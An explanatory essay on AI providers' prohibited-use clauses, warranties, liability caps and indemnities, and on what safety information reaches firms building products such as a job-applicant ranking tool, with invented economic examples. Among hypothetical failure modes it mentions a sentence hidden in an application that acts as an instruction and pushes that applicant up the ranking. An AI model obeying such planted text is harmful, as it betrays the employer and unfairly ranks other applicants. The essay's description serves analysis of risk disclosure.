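# AI providers' prohibited-use clauses, liability, and the safety information that reaches integrators

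## What a prohibited-use clause does and what an integrator needs to know

A prohibited-use clause is a binding term in a contract, licence or usage policy that forbids an AI provider's customers to use its model for a stated purpose. Some forbidden purposes, such as fraud, are ones no honest customer would have. Others are ordinary business activities in which a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a home or medical treatment. Legitimate companies want to build AI products for these activities, and some do so despite the prohibition.

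A company in that position needs its supplier to explain how the model was built and tested and where it tends to fail, and to give it enough access to test the model for the new purpose. A supplier that has forbidden that purpose has a reason to provide none of this, and under some laws it has the right not to. A clause that keeps some unsuitable products off the market may therefore make the remaining ones more dangerous, and the dispute is over which effect is larger.

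### The supply chain of a hiring tool

For example, a small software firm might sell a tool to recruiters. A recruiter uploads a job description and four hundred applications, and gets back a ranked list with a one-line justification for each candidate. The firm's software sends each application, with instructions the firm wrote, to a general chat assistant run by a large AI company, then turns the replies into scores. The firm has not trained a model itself.

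The AI company is the provider because it develops the model and supplies it to others. The software firm is the integrator because it builds its own product on another company's model. The employer that uses this product to screen applicants is the deployer. The applicant has no say in any of these decisions and may never learn that software ranked her.

Lawyers and legislators use "deployer" and "user" in conflicting ways. For instance, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for the integrator and calls the employer the "user".

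| Role | In the example | Term in the EU AI Act | Term in Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company behind the chat assistant | Provider of a general-purpose AI model or system | Developer |
| Integrator | The firm that sells the ranking tool | Downstream provider, or provider of a high-risk AI system | Deployer |
| Deployer | The employer | Deployer | User |
| Affected person | The applicant | Affected person | Recipient |

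Real chains are often longer. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the assistant and the model inside it may come from different companies. For example, OpenAI makes both the GPT model and ChatGPT, while Microsoft's Copilot is a Microsoft system built on an OpenAI model. A company in Microsoft's position may lack full information about the model it resells. A cloud service can add another link, and the integrator may then have a contract with the cloud company but not with the model's developer. The developer, in turn, may not know that anyone is using its model to rank job applicants.

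Even in the short version of the chain, no single organisation has all the relevant knowledge. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, observe that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not what customers will do with them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt it in the settings where harm occurs. The organisations that use the product understand their own use best but may not know about weaknesses found further up the chain. In the hiring case, the provider may have measured how well the assistant handles long documents, while the employer knows what makes a good ward nurse. The integrator starts without either kind of knowledge and has to bring the two together.

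Older hiring software posed less of a problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose models with systems trained for one task. The developer of a single-task system knew its purpose, often worked on it with the customer, and could check its predictions against past cases with known outcomes. A general-purpose model has no single task to check it against. Its developer can name hiring as a likely use, but cannot foresee every product or the instructions each integrator will write.

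### Prohibitions, conditions and notes in a model card

Providers restrict sensitive uses in three main ways, which differ in what they demand of the integrator.

A flat prohibition rules out a purpose whatever precautions the customer takes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain one that comes close to covering the hiring tool. Customers may not evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. A tool that guessed at an applicant's agreeableness from her cover letter would probably breach this prohibition.

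A conditional permission allows a use if the integrator or its customers take stated precautions. OpenAI generally treats employment decisions this way, and bars automating high-stakes actions in that field only where no human reviews them. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar term, which requires "human supervision" of automated decisions that seriously harm a person's rights. A tool that leaves the decision to a recruiter may satisfy either company's term. Both companies put these terms in lists of forbidden conduct, so a term's heading doesn't reliably show whether the use is banned outright or allowed with precautions.

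The most detailed condition is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" by name. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was used. Such terms can change quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic limited its safeguards for employment and similar uses to outputs that consumers see, and excluded dealings between businesses. The safeguards apparently did not apply to a ranking that only an employer's recruiters saw. The current version of the policy has no such exclusion. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies, dates that version to 12 November 2026.

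Prohibitions and conditions both legally bind the customer because developers write them into terms of service or model licences (Klyman, 2024, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*). Anthropic applies its policy to developers who buy access directly, customers who come through a cloud company, and end users of products that contain its model. It may warn customers who break the rules, slow their access or cut it off.

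An out-of-scope note in a model card does not bind anyone the way a prohibited-use clause does. A model card is a public document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. It might say that nobody has evaluated the model for employment decisions. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service seldom refer to them. An integrator who ignores the note normally breaches nothing. But the integrator can learn something from the note about what has been tested, which a bare prohibition need not reveal.

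Requiring human review as a condition of use also leaves a gap, because a recruiter with full authority to overrule the ranking still has to know which errors to look for. If the tool undervalues candidates with career breaks and nobody has told her, she may review every list conscientiously and still miss the error. Human review is therefore more useful when the reviewer has information about the model.

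### Three kinds of safety information

An integrator may need three things from a provider: technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Article 25(2) of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires the original provider of a system to supply all three when another company turns it into a high-risk system, unless the original provider has clearly ruled that change out. Ranking job applicants is one of the high-risk purposes listed in the Act. The detailed requirements for these purposes apply from 2 December 2027, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026).

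Technical documentation for the hiring tool would begin with what the provider designed the assistant to do and which version the integrator is buying. Schnurr lists further items that a supplier may need to share: the general content of the training data, known gaps in it, any steps to correct bias, the results of bias assessments, and the scope and method of the tests. The integrator could learn from these, for example, whether anyone had tested the assistant on applications in Polish or only in English. The integrator can't reconstruct such facts itself, because the provider holds the training data and the internal test records, and asking the assistant about its own training is no substitute for them.

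Known limitations and failure modes are the specific ways the model goes wrong. In hypothetical entries, the hiring firm might learn that scores shift with the order in which applications arrive, that the assistant sometimes invents a qualification when it summarises a long career, or that a sentence hidden in an applicant's file can act as an instruction to the model and push that applicant to the top. Schnurr's list also includes conditions that worsen performance, security weaknesses, and serious incidents in other products that contain the same model.

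The integrator is most clearly at a disadvantage with those incidents. It sees its own customers' complaints, while the provider may hear about failures from thousands of companies. The integrator cannot always get the missing information by asking. Schnurr distinguishes information that a customer requests from information that a supplier volunteers, and argues that volunteering matters most where the customer may not know that the information exists. For example, if the provider discovers that an update has changed how the assistant scores older applicants, an integrator that has not noticed the change has no reason to ask about it.

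Access for testing means the practical ability to run the model under controlled conditions. The hiring firm might submit several thousand pairs of applications, each pair identical except for a name or date of birth, and compare the scores. The results are of little use unless the model version stays fixed during the test and remains available afterwards. The firm may also need the provider's logs, which customers who use a model over the internet typically cannot see. It also needs permission to run the test. OpenAI's policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, but a passage on model training allows evaluation and benchmarking, so a cautious firm could reasonably wonder which provision applies to its test.

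An integrator can and should do some of this work alone. Schnurr accepts that a company can in principle test the performance of its finished product independently, using the supplier's information to help find the causes of poor results. Wang and colleagues give a stronger reason for such tests. Benchmark scores for a base model are a weak guide to its performance in a real product, because the integrator's instructions and any further training can markedly change how the model behaves. Complete disclosure by the provider would tell the firm where to look for problems, though it would not show that the hiring tool is fair. That guidance would be valuable to a small firm that must choose a few hundred tests out of countless possible ones.

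Providers also have good reasons to withhold some safety information. Test results and training methods can be trade secrets, and a published list of weaknesses helps attackers as well as integrators. Schnurr proposes sorting the information by sensitivity. General facts would go on a public website, performance data would be shared under a confidentiality agreement, and the most sensitive material would go to a regulator or a trusted third party. This proposal doesn't help an integrator if the provider has no obligations to it.

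### Two accounts of the clause's effect

On the first account, the clause keeps models out of uses they are unfit for. The provider knows the model's weaknesses and has not tested it for hiring. It cannot test for every purpose customers might have, so it rules out those where untested behaviour would do the most damage. Firms that respect their contracts then choose a more suitable product or drop the idea. The clause also lets the provider keep selling a general tool to everyone else without taking on the duties that come with hiring. Schnurr, whose paper had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among others, defends the supplier's freedom to exclude high-risk uses partly on this ground. He warns that suppliers who find the duty to share information uncertain or excessive may withhold their products from high-risk fields altogether, including those, such as medicine, where AI could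 do a great deal of good.

On the second account, the integrator builds the hiring tool despite the clause. The provider rarely checks what its customers build and collects its fees either way. The clause's only effects are that the provider sends no documentation or warnings, the integrator hesitates to ask questions that would reveal the breach, and the provider points to its terms when applicants complain. Klyman finds that usage policies are hard to enforce and that developers seldom disclose how they enforce them, which makes this account more plausible but does not establish it. Schnurr also sees the danger, and would not let a supplier rely on "superficial declarations" if it has a contract for the high-risk product and its marketing or other conduct shows that it accepted the use.

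Both accounts can be true, but of different firms. A large software company with a legal department may read the clause and decide not to go ahead. A start-up with two employees may never open the policy, or may read it and go ahead anyway. The net effect depends on how many firms the clause deters and how much worse the others do without the safety information.

The more harm each tool does without the provider's safety information, the more firms a prohibited-use clause must deter to reduce total harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 firms would build hiring tools if the provider allowed the use and gave them safety information, and that each tool would wrongly reject 10 qualified applicants a year, for a total of 1,000. Now suppose the provider prohibits the use and provides no safety information, and each tool built anyway wrongly rejects 15. If the deterred firms cause no harm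 by other means, the clause must deter at least 34 firms to bring the total below 1,000. It would need to deter only 10 if each of the remaining tools wrongly rejected 11 applicants, but 51 if each rejected 20.

More generally, write *h* for the harm per firm with the information, *H* for the larger harm without it, and *a* for the harm that follows when a deterred firm, or its would-be customers, do something else instead. As long as *a* is smaller than *H*, the clause reduces total harm only if the share of firms it deters exceeds

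(*H* − *h*) / (*H* − *a*).

The alternative matters because employers still have to choose among applicants. They may go back to tired recruiters skimming four hundred files, or move to another provider's model with looser terms. If that alternative does as much harm as an informed tool would have done, *a* equals *h* and the threshold is 100 per cent, so deterrence would have to be perfect just to break even.

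This arithmetic makes two assumptions that bias it in opposite directions. The first is that the provider would have shared useful information if it had permitted the use. If the provider tells its permitted customers almost nothing, *H* is close to *h*, and a clause that deters even a few firms is likely to do some good. The second is that the firms are alike, but those that obey a prohibition are probably more careful, and their tools would have done less harm than average. If so, the number of firms deterred overstates the harm avoided, and the remaining firms are the ones that most need a warning.

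## What economic theory predicts about restrictions and silence

A provider that forbids hiring tools and stays silent about its model's weaknesses is betting that few firms will build them anyway. The number of firms it must deter depends partly on how many more would build such tools if it allowed them. The calculation below extends the earlier break-even arithmetic. It again uses invented figures and is not taken from a published model.

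### Three arrangements compared

Suppose the clause deters a share *d* of would-be integrators. Let *a* now be the chance that an informed firm's product causes a serious accident in a given year, and *b* the same chance for an uninformed firm's product. If deterred firms do no harm by other means, the earlier threshold becomes 1 − *a*/*b*. A silent ban then causes fewer accidents than permission with information only if *d* is greater than this threshold.

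Suppose the yearly accident rate is 1 per cent for firms that receive safety information (*a*) and 3 per cent for firms that don't (*b*), and that 600 firms want to integrate the model. If the provider permits the use and shares the information, there will be six accidents a year. A ban without the information leads to fewer accidents only if fewer than 200 firms ignore it, so it must deter more than two thirds of them.

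Permission would probably also attract firms that would never have considered the use otherwise. If it raised the number of firms from 600 to 900, their informed products would cause nine accidents a year, and the ban would need to deter only half of the original 600 firms to match that total. If permission tripled the number of firms, the ban would lead to the same number of accidents as permission without deterring any of the original 600.

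A provider could also forbid the use and still inform firms that go ahead, for instance by publishing the model's known failures in hiring on the same page as the ban. The accident rate per would-be integrator is then (1 − *d*) × *a*, which is lower than under either other arrangement whenever the clause deters some firms but not all.

| Arrangement | Products built | Accident rate | Expected accidents a year |
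|---|---|---|---|
| Permit and inform | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Permit and inform, half as many firms again | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Forbid and stay silent, half deterred | 300 | 3% | 9 |
| Forbid and stay silent, two thirds deterred | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| Forbid but inform, half deterred | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| Forbid but inform, two thirds deterred | 200 | 1% | 2 |

A provider may still avoid combining a ban with safety information, because the information may weaken the ban. A start-up that finds a page of advice on hiring failures may conclude that the provider doesn't mind hiring tools, and the advice makes a tool easier to build. But at these accident rates, informing firms reduces accidents unless it more than triples the number that go ahead. If 200 firms would ignore a silent ban, informing them can't increase accidents even if all 600 then build. If only 100 would ignore it, accidents increase once more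 than 300 build. The risk is therefore serious mainly where a silent ban already works very well.

The provider may also fear creating a record of what it knew. If it sends a supplier of recruiting software a list of the model's failures in hiring tasks, it would struggle to deny later that it knew about the hiring tool. How much that matters in court depends on the liability rules, but the fear can keep a company quiet whatever the rules are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes common legal advice that companies should avoid putting dangers in writing, and argues that without documentation requirements developers have a perverse incentive to follow it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised a similar concern about disclosing a risk before a fix exists, and suggested legal safe harbours for those who do. Publishing the failures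 on a public page would reduce the problem, because the page would not show that the provider knew of any particular firm, though it would show that the provider foresaw the use.

So far the calculation counts only accidents, not the benefits of the hiring tools. Suppose an accident costs €1 million, so that the expected harm per product is €10,000 a year with the information and €30,000 without it. If each tool brings €20,000 a year of benefit compared with what employers would otherwise do, it is worth having only with the information. Permitting and informing is then better than a silent ban, however many products the ban deters, because the ban deters worthwhile products and leaves the rest doing more harm than good. Forbidding but informing is also worse than permitting and informing, because it still deters worthwhile products.

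If the benefit is only €5,000, even informed tools do more harm than good, and there is a case for a ban. But a silent ban improves on permission only if it deters more than 80 per cent of firms, because each uninformed tool does five times the net harm of an informed one. These totals also leave out how the gains and losses are distributed, since employers and software firms receive most of the benefit while applicants suffer the wrongful rejections.

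This arithmetic uses fixed accident rates, as if the provider already had useful information and only had to decide whether to share it. Economists have studied separately why companies learn about dangers, why they reveal them, and how suppliers and customers divide the work of making a product safer. None of the models below includes a supplier that forbids a use but still sells to firms that ignore the ban, so applying them to prohibited-use clauses takes some interpretation.

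### Whether a provider learns about the risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed when the law gives people whose activities may harm others a reason to find out how dangerous those activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, restate his results and extend the analysis to insured companies. In their version, a potential injurer does not know whether an accident would do great or little damage, but can find out before deciding how much to spend on precautions. The information is valuable because it lets the injurer match spending to the danger.

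Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance a model has a bias that would do 100 units of harm in hiring. A test that detects the bias costs 10, and a fix that removes it costs 30. Without the test, society does best to apply the fix anyway, at a cost of 30, because doing nothing means an expected harm of 50. Testing first lowers the expected cost to 25, because the test costs 10 and the fix, needed only half the time, costs 15 on average. A provider that must pay for any harm faces these same costs and will run the test, while one that never pays for harm does best to skip both the test and the fix.

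Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and Shavell concludes that this rule leads to the right amount of both learning and care. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took too little care, so the result depends on what courts count as care. Under a "complete" negligence rule, an injurer that failed to find out about the risk is negligent whatever precautions it took. Other versions judge its precautions by what an informed injurer would have done. Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can make the incentive to learn too strong, because an injurer that meets the standard escapes liability. If a court considered only what a provider actually knew, the provider would have a reason not to test, since a test could only raise the standard it had to meet.

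An uninformed company pays an insurance premium based on the average risk, while one that discovers its product is dangerous may have to pay more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse company may therefore prefer not to know, even under strict liability, if the savings from better precautions would not make up for the risk of a higher premium. They also show that insurers can remove this effect by giving a rebate to policyholders who investigate and then take extra care. This problem probably matters more for a small integrator, which one large claim could ruin, than for a wealthy provider.

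The optimistic result for strict liability depends on assumptions that AI supply chains often violate. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's version, only one party's care affects the risk, that party can afford to pay for the damage, and courts can see exactly how careful it was. With a hiring tool, the provider's testing and the integrator's design both affect the risk. A start-up with two employees may go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone its tool wrongly rejected, and most of those people will never learn what happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law to such chains and warns that where several parties can each reduce harm, a party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in prevention. The provider is in that position if a prohibited-use clause shifts all the liability to the integrator.

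### Whether a provider reveals what it has learned

A provider that has tested its model for use in hiring must still decide whether to disclose the results. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) compare a law that requires firms to disclose everything they know about their products' risks with one that lets them choose whether to disclose it. In their model, each firm sells a different product and does not know at first how much harm the product will cause, but can pay to find out. Buyers know the general range of risks but cannot tell whether a particular firm has tested its product. They buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect.

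When firms are not liable and disclosure is voluntary, those with good results publish them and those with bad results keep quiet. Buyers become wary of silent firms, but they can't assume the worst because some of these firms have never tested. If harm is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half the firms have tested, Polinsky and Shavell's equilibrium condition implies that buyers will expect a harm of about 59 from any silent firm. A firm that has found a harm of 95 therefore benefits from staying silent. Buyers also somewhat overestimate the harm from untested products, which is 50 on average.

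Mandatory disclosure ends this concealment but discourages testing, because a firm can no longer hide a bad result. With less testing, fewer firms discover that their products are safe, and buyers miss some good ones. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they find no simple condition that determines which.

Their answer depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, firms take the required care in making the product and so owe nothing for the remaining harm. Buyers bear that harm, as they would without liability, and either disclosure rule can again be better. Under strict liability, buyers receive full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure. Firms still have a reason to investigate the risk, because their expected compensation payments affect the prices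 they should charge.

This changes again if buyers can reduce the harm themselves, such as by taking a drug only with meals, a case Polinsky and Shavell discuss in their concluding remarks. If careless buyers lose their right to compensation, a strictly liable firm has a reason to disclose even bad news. It pays for accidents and loses sales when precautions are a burden, so it gains when customers take only the right precautions. A firm without liability also gains something by helping customers take precautions, but it would still hide sufficiently bad results.

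An integrator's position is closest to the case where precautions are possible. For example, a firm that knows its scores shift with the order of applications can shuffle the applications and average the scores. The theory therefore suggests that a provider liable for harm from hiring tools would want to warn the firms that build them, and that a provider without liability would often withhold the worst results.

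In Polinsky and Shavell's model, though, the buyers are also the people who suffer the harm, whereas job applicants don't buy hiring tools. An integrator that doesn't pay for wrongful rejections has little reason to pay more for an AI model that causes fewer of them, so a provider loses less by staying silent than a firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model would. Firms in their model can also state a product's risk as a single credible figure, but the risk of a hiring tool depends partly on instructions that the provider has never seen.

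The model also leaves out the risk that knowledge may be used as evidence of fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies may suppress the findings of accident investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. The claim about AI is an inference from a neighbouring field, but it is consistent with the legal advice against written warnings.

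A provider that owes information only for the uses it allows is in much the same position as a firm that discloses voluntarily. If it tests its model for hiring, for example, and the results are good, it can permit the use, disclose the results and win customers. If the results are bad, or it never runs the tests, it can forbid the use and say nothing. An integrator can't tell from the ban whether the model did badly in tests or was never tested. Voluntary disclosure encourages testing because the results might be good, but this advantage shrinks if firms buy access for hiring despite the ban. Lifting the ban would then bring in few new sales, so the provider would gain little from discovering that its model was good at hiring.

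### Who does the work of making the product safer

The provider's silence would matter less if the provider made its model safe enough for hiring anyway, or if the integrator could add whatever safety was missing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its technology, who correspond to the provider and the integrator. They add a regulator to the game from their earlier *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023). The two companies agree on how to share revenue, the provider chooses how safe to make the technology, and the integrator then decides how much safety to add. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it contributes.

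Suppose the provider and the integrator split the revenue equally and every cost and revenue parameter equals one. If the provider delivers safety *x* and the integrator raises it to *y*, the provider's profit is *y*/2 − *x*² and the integrator's is *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)². Laufer and colleagues' formulas then give the following outcomes.

| Minimum safety level set by law | Provider adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
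|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the integrator only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the provider and 1.0 for the integrator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety rule for the integrator alone makes the product less safe than no rule would, however the companies split the revenue, as long as each receives a share. Without a rule, the provider invests in safety because its revenue depends on the result. Once the law obliges the integrator to reach a safety level of 0.4, the provider can invest nothing and still collect its share of the revenue from a product at that level. A minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway cannot lower safety. Suitable minimums for both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits, because each can then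 rely on the other to do its part.

If the law holds an integrator to safety requirements but releases a provider that has prohibited the use, the incentives may resemble those in the second row. But the result depends on how the economic model treats costs and revenue. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies one provider that sells to several competing firms and finds no such backfiring. A minimum safety level for the firms alone never lowers total investment in safety, though a very strict one may lead them to stop using the provider's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which assumes quadratic costs and leaves out direct competition and detailed bargaining over fees. Backfiring is therefore a possibility to guard against, but neither paper tests how likely it is in a real market.

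In Tsoy's model, the provider bears no liability or reputational damage when accidents happen. It still invests in safety, because accidents cost its customer firms money and they will pay more for safer AI. But the provider captures only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates its own fee and they have no way to act together. The firms themselves, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because they compete with each other.

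Firms in this economic model can also make up for a provider that invests little in safety. Over a wide range, they invest more when the provider invests less, so the final product is equally safe but costs them more. They can do this because they know how safe the provider's AI model was when they received it. Laufer and colleagues make the same assumption, which rules out the silence at issue here. Real integrators often know much less, so they can spend heavily on safety and still miss a flaw that nobody has told them about. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Supply Chains* that explanations pass imperfectly from one company to the next, and vendors interviewed for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) often couldn't obtain details of the models inside their own products.

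A ban on hiring tools also interferes with the fees that reward the provider for safety in Tsoy's model. A firm that builds such a tool in breach of its contract can't openly offer to pay more for a model that ranks applicants fairly. The provider still gains from improvements that all its customers value, such as fewer invented facts, but it earns little by correcting errors that appear only in hiring. Tsoy also assumes that firms bear the cost of accidents, but a hiring firm does so only if rejected applicants, or a regulator acting for them, discover the error and complain. If neither does, the integrator has no more financial reason than the provider to prevent the error.

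## What providers' terms forbid, disclaim and promise

An integrator, such as the firm behind the hiring tool, might offer to pay extra for a promise that the provider will report every serious failure it discovers. The provider might agree, but only for customers that follow its usage policy. A firm that built a forbidden product would then lose these warnings because of the prohibited-use clause.

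OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise safety warnings to anyone in their standard business terms. On paper, at least, a customer that breaks the usage policy therefore loses no right to them. It mainly risks losing access to the model and some legal protection.

### Which uses the policies restrict

Klyman's April 2024 survey of prohibitions is the widest. It covers the policies of 30 developers, gathered from their terms of service, model licences and separate policy documents. Klyman read each policy line by line, listed every distinct forbidden use, and then checked all 30 policies against the resulting list of 127 restrictions.

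The developers' policies focused less on high-stakes business uses than on misinformation and harassment, which each appeared in 26 policies. Only eight policies restricted medical advice. Five developers (Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also restricted legal and financial advice. Klyman counts seven policies that restrict surveillance but names only five developers that do so. Discrimination appeared in 21 policies. A biased hiring tool might breach such a term, but the term doesn't rule out all hiring tools.

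These counts are rough. Klyman recorded a restriction only where a policy's wording was nearly identical to the category's, so he may have missed policies that word the same rule differently. He also recorded each restriction only as present or absent, so a total ban on medical advice and a ban on medical advice without a doctor's involvement could look the same.

A long list of restrictions also doesn't show that a developer is cautious. Anthropic had 69 restrictions, OpenAI had 46 and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. But developers that let anyone download their models averaged 24.5 restrictions, slightly more than the average of 20 for those that kept control of their models. One explanation Klyman offers is that developers of downloadable models often can't enforce their policies against individual users, so they lose little by adding another prohibition. He also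 notes that more than 40 of the 127 restrictions concern potentially illegal content, which he takes as a sign that developers want to reduce their liability.

The differences between policies create work for integrators that use several models. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60 per cent of the 127 categories. A hiring firm that switched models there to cut costs could find that its product breached the new developer's policy.

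In November 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had requirements for high-stakes uses in their terms, while DeepSeek did not, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026). The four companies gave similar examples of these uses, including employment, housing, insurance and medicine. xAI had only a single clause on the subject, and Anthropic had the most extensive terms overall. The comparison may have exaggerated Anthropic's lead a little, because it started with a table of Anthropic's clauses, then checked the other companies' terms against them and added anything missing.

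Davidson and colleagues also noticed that some companies were selling products in fields where their terms disclaimed certain uses or classed them as high-risk. OpenAI stated in its terms that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The same month, Anthropic, which classed healthcare as a high-risk use, announced Claude for Healthcare and promoted it for tasks such as coordinating patient care.

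This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a company can answer health questions without offering a diagnosis, and Anthropic's policy allowed medical uses with precautions. But it gives an integrator another reason to wonder what a restriction means, since a provider that sells its own medical product may write a cautious clause about medicine just to limit its liability.

### What earlier terms disclaimed

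Most providers supply their models "as is", meaning the customer accepts them with any faults. They usually also disclaim warranties (promises about quality), cap the damages they might owe, and ask the customer for an indemnity, a promise to pay the provider's losses or legal costs if a third party brings a claim.

The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared such clauses in the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI, and found no sign that the companies gave integrators guarantees. All five supplied their products "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded liability for most types of damage. According to the text, all five also limited their liability to $200 or the price paid, although the accompanying table shows no such limit for Meta. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk,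 wanted to test an argument made in the debate over the EU's AI Act that the law need only regulate finished products, because integrators would insist on information and guarantees from their suppliers.

Anthropic then had the broadest indemnity of the five. A business that used its models had to cover essentially any claim related to that use, even if the business had followed the terms. The institute concluded that small European companies were taking on risks they probably didn't understand and lacked the bargaining power to change. The institute showed convincingly that integrators had no enforceable assurances, but it didn't examine what the providers told customers outside their contracts.

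Consumers were in much the same position two years later. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat from the viewpoint of a consumer in the EU. For each service, two people separately answered 59 questions about the terms as they stood on 6 November 2025, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. None of the six providers gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability. All six could change the service without notice and made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs complied with the rules.

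All six providers listed things users must not do, but none said what its service was suitable for. The hiring firm faces the same difficulty, because a provider may not have tested its model for a use it doesn't forbid. Pandit and colleagues left out enterprise terms, so their findings don't apply directly to integrators, who usually have fewer legal protections than consumers but more room to negotiate.

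They found a clause in which Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to. If other providers adopted similar terms for businesses, an integrator might hear less about failures in other companies' products.

Pandit and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which Edwards and co-authors read the terms of 13 providers, mainly for their effects on copyright and data protection. Those providers unconditionally assigned the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content to users. Edwards and co-authors argued that providers were starting to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like a website that only hosts what other people post. Pandit and colleagues object that an output depends on the provider's model and hidden instructions as well as the user's request.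 The hiring firm, for example, can rewrite its own instructions, but it can't inspect or correct the training that leads a model to mark down career breaks.

### Business terms in late 2026

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of 23 November 2026, apply to both integrators and companies that use its models internally. OpenAI's equivalent is the Services Agreement. The current version is dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, which last captured it in October, reports a liability cap, an indemnity for intellectual property claims and grounds for suspension that match those in the May 2025 version. In the table, OpenAI's contract details come from the May 2025 version, and its use restrictions come from its current policy.

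| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes uses forbidden outright | Classifying people by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data; predicting crime solely from personal traits or profiling | Some surveillance and criminal justice uses (November 2025 terms), but no whole industry |
| High-stakes uses allowed on conditions | Automated actions in employment, housing, credit, medicine and other fields, with human review; tailored advice that requires a licence, with a licensed professional involved | Recommendations in employment, housing, credit, medicine and other fields, with qualified human review and disclosure that AI was used |
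| Quality | "As is", except that the service must match its documentation when the customer follows the agreement | "As is", with no warranty of accuracy or fitness |
| Liability cap | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| When the provider indemnifies the customer | Intellectual property claims, with exceptions | Intellectual property claims over paid use within the terms, with exceptions |
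| When the customer indemnifies the provider | Claims related to a breach, the customer's application, or its inputs and outputs | Claims related to the customer's inputs, or to a breach of the usage policy and certain other terms |
| Promise to report defects | None; notice only of updates that materially reduce functionality | None |
| What a customer in breach may lose | Access, the documentation warranty, and protection against claims by OpenAI for indirect losses | Access, and the indemnity for intellectual property claims |

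For Google, Meta and Microsoft, the studies offer only older evidence or evidence about consumer terms.

| Provider | Business terms in late 2026 | Older or consumer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Not checked | Human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm rights (2024 policy); liability limited to $200 or the price paid (2023); no warranties for consumers (November 2025) |
| Meta | Not checked | Supply "as is" (2023); restrictions on legal and financial advice, and an indemnity from users for any claim related to their use of its Llama models (2024) |
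| Microsoft | Not checked | No warranties for consumers who use Copilot, and responsibility for outputs on the user (November 2025) |

The caps matter far more to a small integrator than to a large provider. Suppose the hiring firm pays €3,000 a month for a model, and an unannounced change makes the model's rankings so erratic that the firm loses €500,000 in business. Under either contract, the provider would normally owe nothing for lost profits and at most €36,000 for any other losses. Anthropic's limits apply even if it was negligent or knew that the damage was possible.

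Neither contract puts such a cap on the customer's indemnity. If rejected applicants sued OpenAI over the hiring tool, the firm might have to pay OpenAI's costs and any damages, even if it had followed the usage policy, because the May 2025 agreement covers any claim related to the customer's application. The Anthropic indemnity is now narrower than the one the Future of Life Institute described in 2023. It requires either a breach or a claim related to the customer's inputs, and it excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law. But a job application is an input, so the indemnity might cover a lawsuit over how the model ranked it even without a breach.

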